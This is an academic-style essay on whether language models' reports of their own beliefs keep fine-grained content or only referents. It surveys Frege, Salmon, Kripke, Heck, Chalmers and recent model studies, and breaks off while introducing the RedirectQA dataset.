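# Whether AI reports of their own beliefs keep specific content or only what the beliefs are about, and how to test it

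## What a belief report can keep and what it can lose

A belief report is a statement about what somebody believes. People report the beliefs of others ("Lois believes that Superman can fly") and their own ("I believe that Superman can fly"). Large language models also produce first-person reports when a user asks what they believe. Such a report may preserve the belief in full detail, only which thing the belief is about, or even less. Philosophers of language worked out this difference for human reports long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

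Their stock example comes from the Superman comics. Lois Lane doesn't know that Superman and her colleague Clark Kent are the same man. She says that Superman can fly but that Clark Kent can't. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" are co-referring terms, which means they have the same referent, the object that a name or description picks out. In most sentences, swapping one such term for the other doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. If Superman is strong, Clark Kent is strong. Belief reports are different. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives this inference: Superman is Clark Kent; Lois believes that Superman can fly; so Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly. The premises are true in the story, and the rule is ordinary substitution of one name for another, yet the conclusion looks false. An opaque context is a sentence frame, such as "Lois believes that ...",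 in which swapping co-referring terms seems able to change the truth value.

The German logician Gottlob Frege raised this puzzle in 1892. On his account, Lois has two ways of thinking of one man, called modes of presentation, and a correct report has to indicate the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* gives a reason to take this seriously. Lois accepts both "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong". If the names were interchangeable in a report of her beliefs, she would believe a proposition and its negation. But she is only ignorant, not irrational, and she could not discover the mistake just by thinking carefully. Content is fine-grained if it can differ between two beliefs about the same object and property, as the content of Lois's beliefs seems to. Coarse-grained content depends only on the objects and properties a belief is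 about, or on the situations in which it is true. Philosophers still dispute which kind beliefs have.

Even so, Lois's belief can be reported using either name. A friend who knows the secret can say, "Clark Kent is someone Lois believes can fly." That is a de re report, which is about the thing, however the speaker describes it. A de dicto report is tied to the description under which the believer holds the belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, Sally sees a man laughing across the room and thinks that he is happy, without recognising him as her brother. It is true that Sally's brother is someone she believes is happy, but it seems false that Sally believes that her brother is happy. The entry distinguishes grammatical, semantic and metaphysical versions of the contrast. The semantic version, which matters for testing, counts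 a report as de re if swapping co-referring terms cannot change its truth value. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reporter picks the description in a de re report, and the believer's refusal to accept it is no evidence against the report.

People normally can't sincerely report their own beliefs in words they would reject. Lois can't, for example, because she chooses the words. This may not hold for a language model. Suppose a model has a belief tied to the name "Superman", but the process that writes its report has access only to which man the belief is about and uses whatever name suits the conversation. The model could then say "I believe that Clark Kent can fly", which would be true read de re and false read de dicto. This hypothetical case shows that a report that keeps only the referent need not be mistaken, since it may be true but less specific.

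### The state, the answer and the report

Three things need separate names when we discuss a model's beliefs, although treating them as one does little harm when we discuss a person's. The internal state is whatever in the model serves as the belief. The first-order answer is the model's answer to a question about the world, such as "Is Pelé a footballer?" The belief report is the model's statement about its own belief, such as "I believe that Pelé is a footballer".

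For people, philosophers connect the three with a principle that Saul Kripke called disquotation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. Models are most likely to fail the sincerity condition, because they readily speak in character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that when a model adopts a persona with the worldview of another period, its internal representation of truth shifts only part of the way towards the persona's opinions. An answer given in character is therefore a poor guide to the model's internal state.

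The answer and the report also differ in meaning, even where they agree. G. E. Moore's paradox is evidence of this. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The first half is a first-order answer and the second a belief report. If they had the same content, the sentence would be a contradiction and could not be true. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested such sentences on 12 models, using 200 propositions. Overall, the models placed them between coherent sentences and contradictions, as people do. When the imaginary speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet instead of asserting it, acceptance rose by 40 points on average, and by 53 with reasoning mode on.

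A further experiment suggests that the models understand the connection between assertion and belief less well than that result implies. Zheng and colleagues asked the models which sentences they could say in various states of evidence and belief, and separately which states a speaker of each sentence could be in. The two sets of answers did not match, and the models' written reasoning suggested that they were recalling a rule about the paradox. A model that has learned such a rule could make its belief reports agree with its first-order answers without drawing on any internal state.

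Other studies build the gap between output and state into their method. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) starts from about 50 questions on whether a model believes itself to be sentient. Its second step is to train classifiers on the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text, to estimate whether the model treats its own answer as true. The second step would be pointless if the answer settled the matter. Behaviour can diverge as well. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an agent that moves through a grid with walls, a key and a door. In three cases the model correctly answered that a wall blocked a certain direction and chose that direction anyway. (The questions were about the grid, so strictly these are first-order answers at odds with an action; the study treats them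 as reports of belief.)

One response is to treat the belief as a hidden variable behind many outputs rather than identify it with any single one, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) do in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered the cases correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. This is good evidence that something steadier than the individual answers lies behind them. But the prompts changed the task and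 not the description of the case, so the results are not evidence about modes of presentation.

We can discuss a model's beliefs without deciding whether it has a mind. A propositional attitude is a stance, such as believing or wanting, towards a proposition, such as that it is hot outside. People usually count these attitudes as mental states, so anyone who doubts that machines have minds will doubt that they believe things. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes generalized propositional attitudes, which require no mind, only representations and goals of a kind that can help explain what a system does. A thermostat qualifies because it represents the temperature as, say, 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. Chalmers also distinguishes attitudes that are active at the moment, which a neural network would encode in its activations, from standing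 ones, which it would encode in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers similarly speaks of "quasi-beliefs". Nobody would expect a thermostat to have two modes of presentation for the same temperature, so calling a model's state a belief in this sense leaves open whether the state has fine-grained content that a report could lose.

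### What it is to preserve a difference

We can treat reporting as a function *r* that maps a belief state *s* of the model to *r*(*s*), the report the model gives to a fixed question in that state. Because the model's wording is partly random, *r*(*s*) is a probability distribution over reports. Reporting preserves the difference between two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ if *r*(*s*₁) and *r*(*s*₂) differ systematically. The difference has to recur when someone repeats or rewords the question, and it has to come from the states. A model that merely echoes whichever name the questioner used has preserved nothing. Such echoing is the main hazard for a substitution test, which swaps one term for another and records what changes.

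Now write *o*(*s*) for the object and property that a state concerns. The belief that Superman can fly and the belief that Clark Kent can fly have the same *o*(*s*), namely that man and the ability to fly. Reports carry nothing finer than referents if

*o*(*s*₁) = *o*(*s*₂) implies *r*(*s*₁) = *r*(*s*₂).

This condition is too easy to meet by itself. A model that answered "I have a belief" on every occasion would satisfy it perfectly. For the reports to keep referents, and not less, they must also differ whenever the object or the property does:

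*o*(*s*₁) ≠ *o*(*s*₂) implies *r*(*s*₁) ≠ *r*(*s*₂).

Preservation in this sense is weaker than accuracy. Suppose a model always said "Clark Kent" when its state was tied to "Superman", and "Superman" when its state was tied to "Clark Kent". Each report would give the wrong mode of presentation, but an observer who knew about the swap could recover the right one, so the difference would be preserved. However, *r* can only preserve differences that exist. If a model has a single state where Lois has two, even faithful reports will be the same under both names. Identical reports alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the difference was lost in reporting or never existed.

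### Five levels of detail

Belief reports range from empty to verbatim, with several levels in between. The table uses the belief Lois would express as "Superman can fly". For each level, it shows a report that keeps only that much of the belief, and a different belief that would produce the same report.

| Level of detail | A report that stops there | A belief it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
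| Some state is present | "I have a belief." | Paris is in France |
| Topic | "I have a belief about who can fly." | Superman cannot fly |
| Object and property | "There is a man, call him Superman or Clark Kent, who I believe can fly." | Clark Kent can fly |
| Mode of presentation | "I believe that Superman can fly", or any paraphrase that keeps this way of thinking of him | Superman is able to fly |
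| Exact wording | "The sentence I accept is 'Superman can fly'." | None that differs in its words |

Topic deserves its own level because it is not just a less precise version of object and property. Philosophers have separate theories of topic, and *Theories of Aboutness* (Hawke 2017) compares several. In *Hyperintensionality and Overfitting*, Berto defines a proposition as a set of possible worlds, the situations in which it is true, plus a topic. Adding the topic distinguishes "2 + 2 = 4" from "every square has four sides", which is true in all the same worlds but has a different topic. A report that kept only the topic would be too coarse to show even which side the believer was on. Chalmers similarly points out that finding the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a system is compatible with its representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

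Exact wording is an awkward choice for the most specific level of a belief report. Quine suggested taking seriously the idea that to believe something is to hold a sentence true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a Czech speaker who knows no English but can still believe that Superman can fly. So exact wording seems not to be part of what a belief contains. Yet in some reports, even replacing a word with a synonym matters. A person may doubt that everyone believes all lawyers are attorneys without doubting that everyone believes all lawyers are lawyers. Keeping the wording also doesn't always preserve the mode of presentation. In an example of Quine's, Ralph suspects a man he has seen lurking in a trench coat and trusts the mayor, not knowing that they are the same person. Ralph could say "he" while thinking of the man in either way, and a transcript would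 not show which.

The levels cover content only. A report may get the content right and still present a supposition or a goal as a belief.

A model's reports may not even identify the object and property a belief is about, though the question of whether they keep "specific content or referents only" assumes that they do. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can detect that researchers have planted something in their activations without reliably identifying what it was. An experimenter who compared only "Superman" with "Clark Kent" would get the same report twice from such a model and wrongly conclude that its reports keep referents. To catch this error, the experimenter also needs pairs that differ in the object or the property, such as Superman and Lex Luthor, or flying and not flying, alongside the pairs that differ only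 in the name.

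## Whether belief content is finer than reference, in people and in models

A report can only lose a mode of presentation if the belief had one. Frege's case that beliefs do have them starts from the sentences Lois accepts. With the supporting principles that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplies, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Lois sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is not strong".
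2. Anyone who accepts a sentence in that way believes what it expresses (the principle of disquotation).
3. Anyone who believes a proposition and its negation at the same time is irrational.
4. Lois is not irrational.
5. So "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" express different propositions.

The two sentences in the conclusion have the same structure and predicate, and their names refer to the same thing. The names must therefore contribute something besides their referent.

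A companion argument starts from Lois's refusal to accept "Clark Kent is strong". It uses converse disquotation, the principle that someone who sincerely and competently refuses to accept a sentence does not believe what it expresses. If the names were interchangeable, we would contradict ourselves by reporting that Lois both does and does not believe that this man is strong, whether or not her own beliefs were consistent.

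Frege called what a name contributes beyond its reference its sense. On his account, a name that follows "Lois believes that" refers to its usual sense instead of to the man. The two names therefore refer to different things inside the report, so Frege could keep the rule that co-referring terms are interchangeable.

Pronouns are a problem for this account. Williamson's *Epistemological Consequences of Frege Puzzles* gives the example "You believe that I was born on 6 August 1955". If "I" contributed a first-person mode of presentation, the sentence would credit the listener with a false belief about the listener's own birthday, and no English speaker can hear it that way. Reports about groups raise a similar problem, because many people may believe that Bob Smith will solve a problem in physics while all thinking of Smith differently. Fregeans can reply that the reporter's mode of presentation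 need only resemble the believer's, but it is hard to say how closely.

Williamson argues that first-person reports face the same problem, even though the reporter and the believer are the same person. Penny learned the word "furze" from bushes with yellow flowers and the word "gorse" from bushes with brown needles. The words are synonyms for one shrub, but she doesn't know it. If she begins to suspect it, she can wonder whether her belief that furze has yellow flowers is also a belief that gorse has yellow flowers, if furze is gorse. The question is about her own present belief, in her own words, and it is as hard for her as for anyone else.

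### One content under two guises

The main opponents of Frege start from Millianism. Lederman (2021), in *Fine-grained semantics for attitude reports*, defines it as the view that two names we would ordinarily take to stand for one thing contribute the same meaning to a sentence. Many Millians add Bertrand Russell's idea that a proposition can contain the object it is about. "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" then express the same proposition, made up of a man and the property of being strong.

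Nathan Salmon explains Lois's behaviour by adding a third element to belief, a guise, which is a way of grasping a proposition. Write *B*(*x*, *p*, *g*) for "*x* accepts *p* under guise *g*". Then

*x* believes *p* if and only if *B*(*x*, *p*, *g*) for at least one guise *g*.

Lois accepts the proposition that the man is strong under one guise and its negation under another, so she believes both. Salmon's allies reject premise 3, holding that a person is irrational only if she believes a proposition and its negation under the same guise. They also weaken converse disquotation, so that Lois's refusal shows only that there is some guise under which she does not accept the proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the stronger principle to concluding that Sally didn't walk to school because she didn't walk there naked.

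This view has the counterintuitive consequence that "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is true. Most Millians of this kind say that the sentence is true but misleading, like "John is sober today" when John never drinks. Williamson, who is sympathetic to their position, finds this explanation incomplete. People deny the sentence about Lois rather than just avoiding it, whereas nobody would deny that John is sober today just to avoid suggesting that he drinks. Williamson proposes instead that we usually judge what people believe by whether they would assent to a sentence. This rule of thumb is quick and mostly reliable, but it goes wrong when two sentences express the same proposition.

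Other Millians want to keep the ordinary judgement that the sentence is false. Mark Crimmins and John Perry propose that a report tacitly refers to a way of thinking, so that "Lois believes that Superman is strong" is about her Superman way of thinking of the man. Lederman finds a difficulty for the most prominent theory of this type in linguistics. On that theory, the context supplies functions that turn an object into a description of it. Take "Plato believed that Hesperus was Phosphorus", which uses two names for Venus. The report is true if the context supplies functions *G*₁ and *G*₂ such that, in every world *w* compatible with Plato's beliefs,

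*G*₁(Venus)(*w*) = *G*₂(Venus)(*w*).

But we can always choose the same function twice, so everyone trivially believes that Hesperus is Phosphorus. The sentence "Plato did not believe that Hesperus was Phosphorus" is then false in any normal context, though it seems to be a plain statement of his ignorance of astronomy. We would also naturally use a sentence like this to describe someone who had failed an identity check, a question that tests whether a person or model knows that two terms have the same referent. Lederman responds by developing a theory in which the two names differ in meaning, but remains open to the possibility that such sentences are never true.

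### Contents as sets of possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker's account is coarser still, because it takes the content of a belief to be the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. Superman and Clark Kent are one man in every world where he exists, so the two sentences about his strength pick out the same set. Any two mathematical truths also pick out the same set, because each is true in all worlds. "2 + 2 = 4" therefore has the same content as Fermat's Last Theorem, which looks absurd, since children who have never heard of Fermat know that 2 + 2 = 4. Stalnaker's best-known reply is that the children lack information about language, namely that the sentence stating the theorem expresses a truth.

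Williamson argues that Salmon's side cannot use this example against Stalnaker. "Furze is gorse" would be news to Penny and "furze is furze" would not, even though the two sentences have the same structure and refer to the same shrub. Anyone who explains that difference by guises can explain the mathematical one in the same way. Structured propositions also lead to a paradox that sets of worlds avoid. Given a proposition *p*, there is a different structured proposition for each property of propositions, namely that *p* has that property. So there are at least as many propositions as properties of propositions. But an argument by Georg Cantor shows that there are more properties of propositions than propositions. Defenders of structured propositions have to avoid this contradiction by restricting which properties or propositions exist.

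### Heck's argument from what beliefs explain

So far the evidence has been our judgements about sentences. In *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, Heck (2012) holds that these judgements are a poor guide to belief itself, which psychology studies. Heck asks instead what beliefs must be like to explain what people do.

Fred reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died. He admires Twain's books but isn't much affected. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died, and he is very upset, because Clemens was his neighbour. Fred doesn't know that Twain was Clemens. The obvious explanation is that he is upset because he has just come to believe that Clemens has died. But if belief is simply a relation between a person and a Russellian proposition, without guises, then Fred already believed this when he put down the newspaper, and the grocer's news changed none of his beliefs about the man.

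Heck considers several defences of this simple view. Jerry Fodor once suggested that such cases are rare exceptions to psychological laws, but they are common, since recognising things is a large part of thinking. Heck, for example, once saw a cat outside the window and realised only after a minute or two that it was Heck's own cat, Joe. Another defence is that Fred's new belief is that his eccentric neighbour has died. This doesn't explain why he formed the belief only then. On the simple view, he already believed that the man had died and that the man was his neighbour, and only had to put the two together. The same problem arises if the new belief is that the person called "Sam Clemens" has died. Fred already knew that Clemens was called that, so he should have been able to draw this conclusion from the newspaper.

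Heck concludes that Fred does acquire a new belief from the grocer. Many philosophers would go on to say that the new belief must have a new content, but Heck rejects this last step. Let *D* stand for "has died", *t* for Twain, *c* for Clemens and *n* for Fred's neighbour. Fred can make the first of these inferences but not the second:

*D*(*c*), *c* = *n*, therefore *D*(*n*)

*D*(*t*), *c* = *n*, therefore *D*(*n*)

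The second inference needs the further premise that *t* = *c*. Frege would explain the difference by saying that the premises of the first inference share a sense. But this explanation depends only on whether the senses are the same or different, so it would work just as well if we swapped the senses that Fred attaches to "Twain" and "Clemens". Heck therefore proposes that the two beliefs have the same content and differ in their relations to Fred's other beliefs.

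Heck also suspects that Salmon's position is closer to Frege's than it looks. If guises help to explain behaviour, it is unclear why they shouldn't count as part of content. So part of the dispute is about how to use the word "content". The rest is substantive, because Heck's relations hold between a person's beliefs rather than being a further part of each belief.

### Kripke's Pierre

In Frege's argument, the problem comes from the rule that co-referring names are interchangeable. Saul Kripke tested this diagnosis with a case that doesn't use the rule. Pierre, who speaks only French, hears good things about London and sincerely accepts "Londres est jolie". He later moves to a drab part of London and picks up English from the people around him, without realising that this is the city he had heard about. He now accepts "London is not pretty" but still accepts "Londres est jolie".

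Pierre believes that Londres est jolie, by disquotation in French. Translation should preserve truth, so he believes that London is pretty. He also believes that London is not pretty, by disquotation in English. Yet he is as rational as Lois. Premises 1, 2 and 4 hold, and we derived the forbidden pair of beliefs by translating, without substituting one English name for another. The puzzle also arises without translation. Peter hears of a pianist and a politician, both called Paderewski, and wrongly takes them for two people. He accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" on one occasion and rejects it on another, though the name is the same both times.

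Kripke concluded that these cases strain our whole practice of reporting beliefs, and that Frege's puzzle therefore can't refute Millianism. A Fregean can say that Peter has two modes of presentation of Paderewski, which is surely right. But we still don't know how to answer "Does Peter believe that Paderewski had musical talent?"

Names are imperfect markers of modes of presentation, because someone can think of a thing in the same way under two names, or in two different ways under one name. Pierre's predicament could also arise for a language model, which may answer the same question differently in French and English.

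### What coarse models of belief leave out

Formal theories of knowledge and probability generally use sets of possible worlds as contents. Williamson accepts that this "obliterates" real differences in thinking. For example, Penny may bet at given odds that furze has yellow flowers but refuse to bet at the same odds that gorse has. Because furze is gorse, these theories have only one proposition here and can assign it only one probability. For all-or-nothing belief, we can say that she believes a proposition if she believes it under at least one guise. This rule fails for degrees of belief. If her confidence is 0.9 under one guise and 0.4 under the other, the rule gives the same proposition two probabilities, which is impossible for a probability function.

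A theorist can patch the model by adding impossible worlds in which furze and gorse are different plants. Penny then spreads her confidence over these worlds too, and later evidence can rule them out. Williamson regards this as a useful way to see things from Penny's point of view, not as a discovery about meaning.

Leaving the differences out can also be useful. A small boy who defers to his mother's opinions should be as confident in "Today is my birthday" as she is in "Today is your birthday", not as she is in "Today is my birthday". He needs to learn the state of affairs from her, and copying her way of thinking of it would give the wrong result. Williamson suggests that what people preserve through memory and testimony is often quite coarse. A belief report that omits the mode of presentation may therefore be adequate if the listener only wants to know about the world.

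Introspection may not reveal modes of presentation. Some philosophers picture them as mental files, each collecting what a person takes to be information about one thing. Williamson doesn't know whether the English word "dog" and the French word "chien" go with one file or two cross-referenced files, and he thinks psychologists would have to find out. A model's own account of how it represents a thing may be no more reliable than a person's.

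### What a behavioural test can measure

The table compares the accounts on a single question, whether thinking "Superman is strong" differs in content from thinking "Clark Kent is strong".

| Account | Different content? | What explains Lois's different responses |
|---|---|---|
| Frege | Yes | The names have different senses |
| Salmon | No | She grasps one proposition under two guises |
| Crimmins and Perry | No | Two ways of thinking, which belief reports also convey |
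| Stalnaker | No | She lacks information about what her words express |
| Heck | No | The two beliefs stand in different relations to her other beliefs |

These accounts disagree about content, but all have to allow for differences in cognitive role, the part a belief plays in a person's thinking and behaviour. Lois accepts one sentence and rejects the other, draws different conclusions from the two, and asks only one of the two "men" for help with heavy boxes. We can measure such differences with a behavioural test without deciding whether to call them differences of content.

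It can't show which row of the table is right, because the accounts agree about what Lois will do. It also can't identify a particular mode of presentation just from the fact that she treats two names differently, because, as Heck points out, the same pattern of inferences would appear if the senses were swapped. No test of Lois settles whether "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is true, because that depends on what the report means.

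Failure to find a difference is also weak evidence that none exists. In a variant of Williamson's example, Pat learned "furze" and "gorse" on separate occasions and recognises the plant equally well under each name. She is only slightly less sure that furze is gorse than that furze is furze. A yes-or-no question would not reveal this difference, but a measure of confidence might.

The tester's choice of question also matters. An honest agnostic will answer "No" to "Do you believe that there is a god?" but "I don't know" to "Is there a god?" The belief report and the first-order answer differ, although neither is wrong and no name has changed. A tester who compares a first-order answer under one name with a belief report under another could mistake this difference for an effect of the names.

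### How a model's words could refer

All these accounts assume that Lois's words refer to something. It is disputed whether a language model's words do, because a model trained only on text has never encountered the people or objects, such as apples, that its words would be about.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) base their answer to the question in their title, *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, on externalism, the view that reference depends on connections outside the speaker's head. If ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, they haven't said anything. But when Luke, a student who has read one mistaken sentence about Peano, texts the same words to a friend, he says something false, because Gödel proved it. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, yet his word "Peano" refers to Peano, because his community's use of the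 name traces back to Peano. Speakers can likewise refer to elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart, because they defer to people who can.

If Luke needs so little to refer to Peano, a model may not need much either. The words in its training text have histories of use that lead back to the things they refer to. Whether the model refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs to the community whose use of "Peano" goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think it plausibly does but offer no decisive argument. They allow that reference may require an intention to use words as others do, and leave open whether models can have even a minimal, implicit version of that intention.

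An internalist reply is also available, and it doesn't depend on history. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that meanings are relations among concepts in a conceptual space. On this view, models' words can have meaning without any contact with the things they name, because models clearly represent such relations. Some of how models work fits this account. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that a network represents each word or word fragment as a vector, a point in a space with many dimensions, and that words with similar uses tend to lie close together.

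Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject both replies. They argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have their literal meanings, and that models don't have intentions of the right kind. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else can see this and takes her to mean that kind of bat. What she said still seems false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant. Deference to another speaker can sometimes determine the meaning instead, as when she repeats a sentence she has overheard without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, but they think such cases are unusual.

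The example is persuasive about ambiguous words, but it is less clear that every meaningful use of an unambiguous name needs a fresh intention. The argument also assumes that models have no suitable intentions, which is part of what is in dispute. If the argument is right, a model's sentence "I believe that Superman can fly" has no literal meaning and can't be an accurate report. The model's answers could still vary systematically with the name in the question, and Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from model outputs.

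### Names that a model invents

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, but nobody thinks the photocopier has beliefs. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask how far this comparison applies to language models. They start from the view that models are cultural technologies, like libraries, which pass on meaning without creating any. An obvious difficulty is that models produce new sentences, which they have not copied. But suppose a program takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with "Barack Obama". The result is new and false but still meaningful, and its words and structure come from human text. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models do something similar on a larger scale, producing intelligible text because they were trained on intelligible text.

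Invented names are harder to explain in this way. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and state true facts without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died by execution in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so it could not have inherited that referent from the training text. A second task makes the point more sharply. The model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it and then describes it using those names. The things named did not exist before the model drew them. (The paper assumes that models can do this and does not test it.)

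Lederman and Mahowald also consider whether the reference could come from the intentions of the people who rate a model's answers during training, the model's creators, the user who writes the prompt or the reader. Models trained without human ratings also seem to produce meaningful text, which counts against the raters. As for the creators, two teams might build the same model for different purposes, and that should not change whether its words mean anything. A random process might produce the prompt, in which case there would be no user with any intentions. They find the appeal to readers the most promising, but a reader can understand marks that the wind has blown in the sand just as well as marks a person has made.

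It would be simpler to say that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and this would also predict how the model would answer further questions about Starlight. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. Anyone who gives this theory some credence should therefore count novel reference as some evidence that models have beliefs. One example from GPT-4 is weak evidence by itself, but the argument is conditional and would apply equally to later models.

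In a substitution test, different answers under two co-referring names can come from an instruction or a game as well as from two ways of thinking about the referent. In this example, "Marion Starlight" and "Robespierre" co-refer, but the instructions required the model to treat them differently. If someone had asked it who Marion Starlight really was, a refusal would not have shown that it failed to connect the two names.

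### Causal history and inferential role

The externalist and internalist replies have opposite consequences for fine-grained content. If causal history fixes the content of a model's words, the model needs little to refer to something. It could refer to Peano after reading a single false sentence about him. But the histories of "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both lead back to Venus, so history alone gives the two names the same referential content, however differently the model uses them. Counting the two histories as two contents would make any two names for the same thing differ in content, even for a model that used them interchangeably.

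If inferential role fixes content, two beliefs about the same thing can easily differ in content. People write "Superman" and "Clark Kent" in different contexts, and a model that learns from their text will connect the names with different words. But these distinctions may be too fine. If every inference matters, two people, or two models, would hardly ever believe the same thing. Fred's belief about Clemens would also have had a different content had he not believed that Clemens once lived in Missouri. Heck objects that we could then no longer explain why Fred would still have been upset without the belief about Missouri.

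Counting only a few central inferences avoids this but again loses some of the differences. Heck imagines a language with two symbols for "or". To understand either symbol, a thinker needs only to find the same basic inferences compelling, such as the step from *A* to *A or B*, so the two symbols would express the same concept. Yet someone could accept a sentence containing one symbol and not the corresponding sentence containing the other, because it takes a short proof to see that they are equivalent. So even a theory of content based on inference can assign the same content to two different beliefs.

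Inferential role also does not determine reference. In Hilary Putnam's example, Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the stuff in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets draw the same inferences from "This is water", but they are talking about different substances.

### Chalmers's narrow content

One way to accommodate both sides is to distinguish two kinds of content. Wide content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings and history, while narrow content depends only on what is inside the thinker. People on Earth and Twin Earth who are alike inside share the narrow content of their "water" beliefs but not the wide content.

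David Chalmers gives narrow content a precise form. Consider all the ways the world might turn out to be, as far as anyone could tell by reasoning alone, and call them scenarios. For a typical thinker, the narrow content of "Hesperus" is a function *h* that picks out, in each scenario, roughly the bright object visible in the evening. The narrow content of "Phosphorus" is a function *p* that picks out the one visible in the morning. In the actual scenario, *a*, both give Venus, but in some other scenario, *s*, they give different objects:

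*h*(*a*) = *p*(*a*) = Venus, but *h*(*s*) ≠ *p*(*s*).

This explains how a rational person can doubt that Hesperus is Phosphorus. A second dimension of the theory assigns Venus to both names in every possible world, so the theory also keeps the coarse content.

The case for narrow content is that it seems to guide reasoning and action. Two thinkers who are the same inside will reason alike, whatever their words refer to. Narrow content also appeals to researchers who study the internals of models. Suppose two models had identical weights, but one was trained on Earth and the other on letter-for-letter identical text from Twin Earth. The same prompt would produce the same activations in both, so a researcher would need to know where the training text came from to tell which model was referring to H₂O.

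Williamson objects that, on Chalmers's theory, a word has its narrow content only for a particular individual at a particular time, which makes contents hard to compare. When Penny learns that furze is gorse, both words change their narrow content for her. She can't express the later content beforehand, so she can't properly consider what she would believe after accepting the identity. Williamson also objects to Chalmers's use of what we can know without evidence to explain narrow content. If co-referring names are interchangeable in reports of knowledge, then "We know without evidence that Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true whenever "We know without evidence that Hesperus is Hesperus" is. Knowledge without evidence would then not distinguish the two names, as Chalmers needs it to.

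Comparison would be especially awkward in models. Schüle notes that current networks represent a word differently depending on its context, so "play" has different representations in a sentence about children and in "theatrical play". If those representations help to fix narrow content, a name's narrow content could change within a single conversation. An experimenter who used "Superman" in one prompt and "Clark Kent" in another would have to separate the effect of the name from that of the surrounding text.

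### Behaviour fits more than one assignment of content

Any method of reading content from behaviour faces a more general objection. Hattangadi and Schoubye, following the philosopher David Lewis, point out that any set of sounds or marks has infinitely many possible interpretations. Putnam gave a mathematical argument for a similar conclusion. Take an interpretation on which each name *n* refers to an object *r*(*n*), and each predicate *F* applies to the objects in a set *E*(*F*). Now shuffle all the objects with a permutation π, so that each object is replaced by exactly one object. Let *n* refer to π(*r*(*n*)), and let *F* apply to the shuffled set π[*E*(*F*)]. Then

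*r*(*n*) is in *E*(*F*) if and only if π(*r*(*n*)) is in π[*E*(*F*)].

Every simple sentence is true under the new interpretation exactly when it was true under the old one, and so is every logically complex sentence built from simple ones. "Peano" might refer to a teapot under the new interpretation, and no record of which sentences a speaker or a model accepts could rule that out.

Interpretationists can answer that we should prefer the simplest assignment that explains the behaviour, which is a good reason to ignore the teapot. But simplicity doesn't help us choose between Frege and Salmon, whose explanations of Lois's behaviour are about equally simple and make the same predictions.

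If two names have the same referent before a permutation, they still share a referent after it. Other interpretations don't preserve even this. Somebody who knew only how Lois talks and acts could reasonably conclude that "Superman" and "Clark Kent" are her names for two different men. We know that they name one man because we know the history of the names. Similarly, if a model gives different answers about "furze" and "gorse", its answers alone are compatible with the words naming two different plants. We need facts about how people use the words to show that the model has two ways of handling one plant.

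## Whether a model's stored facts follow the entity or the name

The easiest way to check whether a model has two ways of thinking about one thing is to ask about the thing itself, rather than about the model's beliefs, using each name in turn. If the answers never change with the name, there may be no finer distinction for a report of the model's beliefs to preserve. Different answers still need explaining, because the model may never have come across one of the names.

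### RedirectQA

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, built a dataset, RedirectQA, to find out how much the name matters. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, which send a search for "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". Wikipedia's editors label many of these redirects by type, such as pseudonym or misspelling. Some redirects are not alternative names (a book's title may lead to its author's article), so the researchers kept 33 types that clearly are. They also dropped any name that was the label of another entity.

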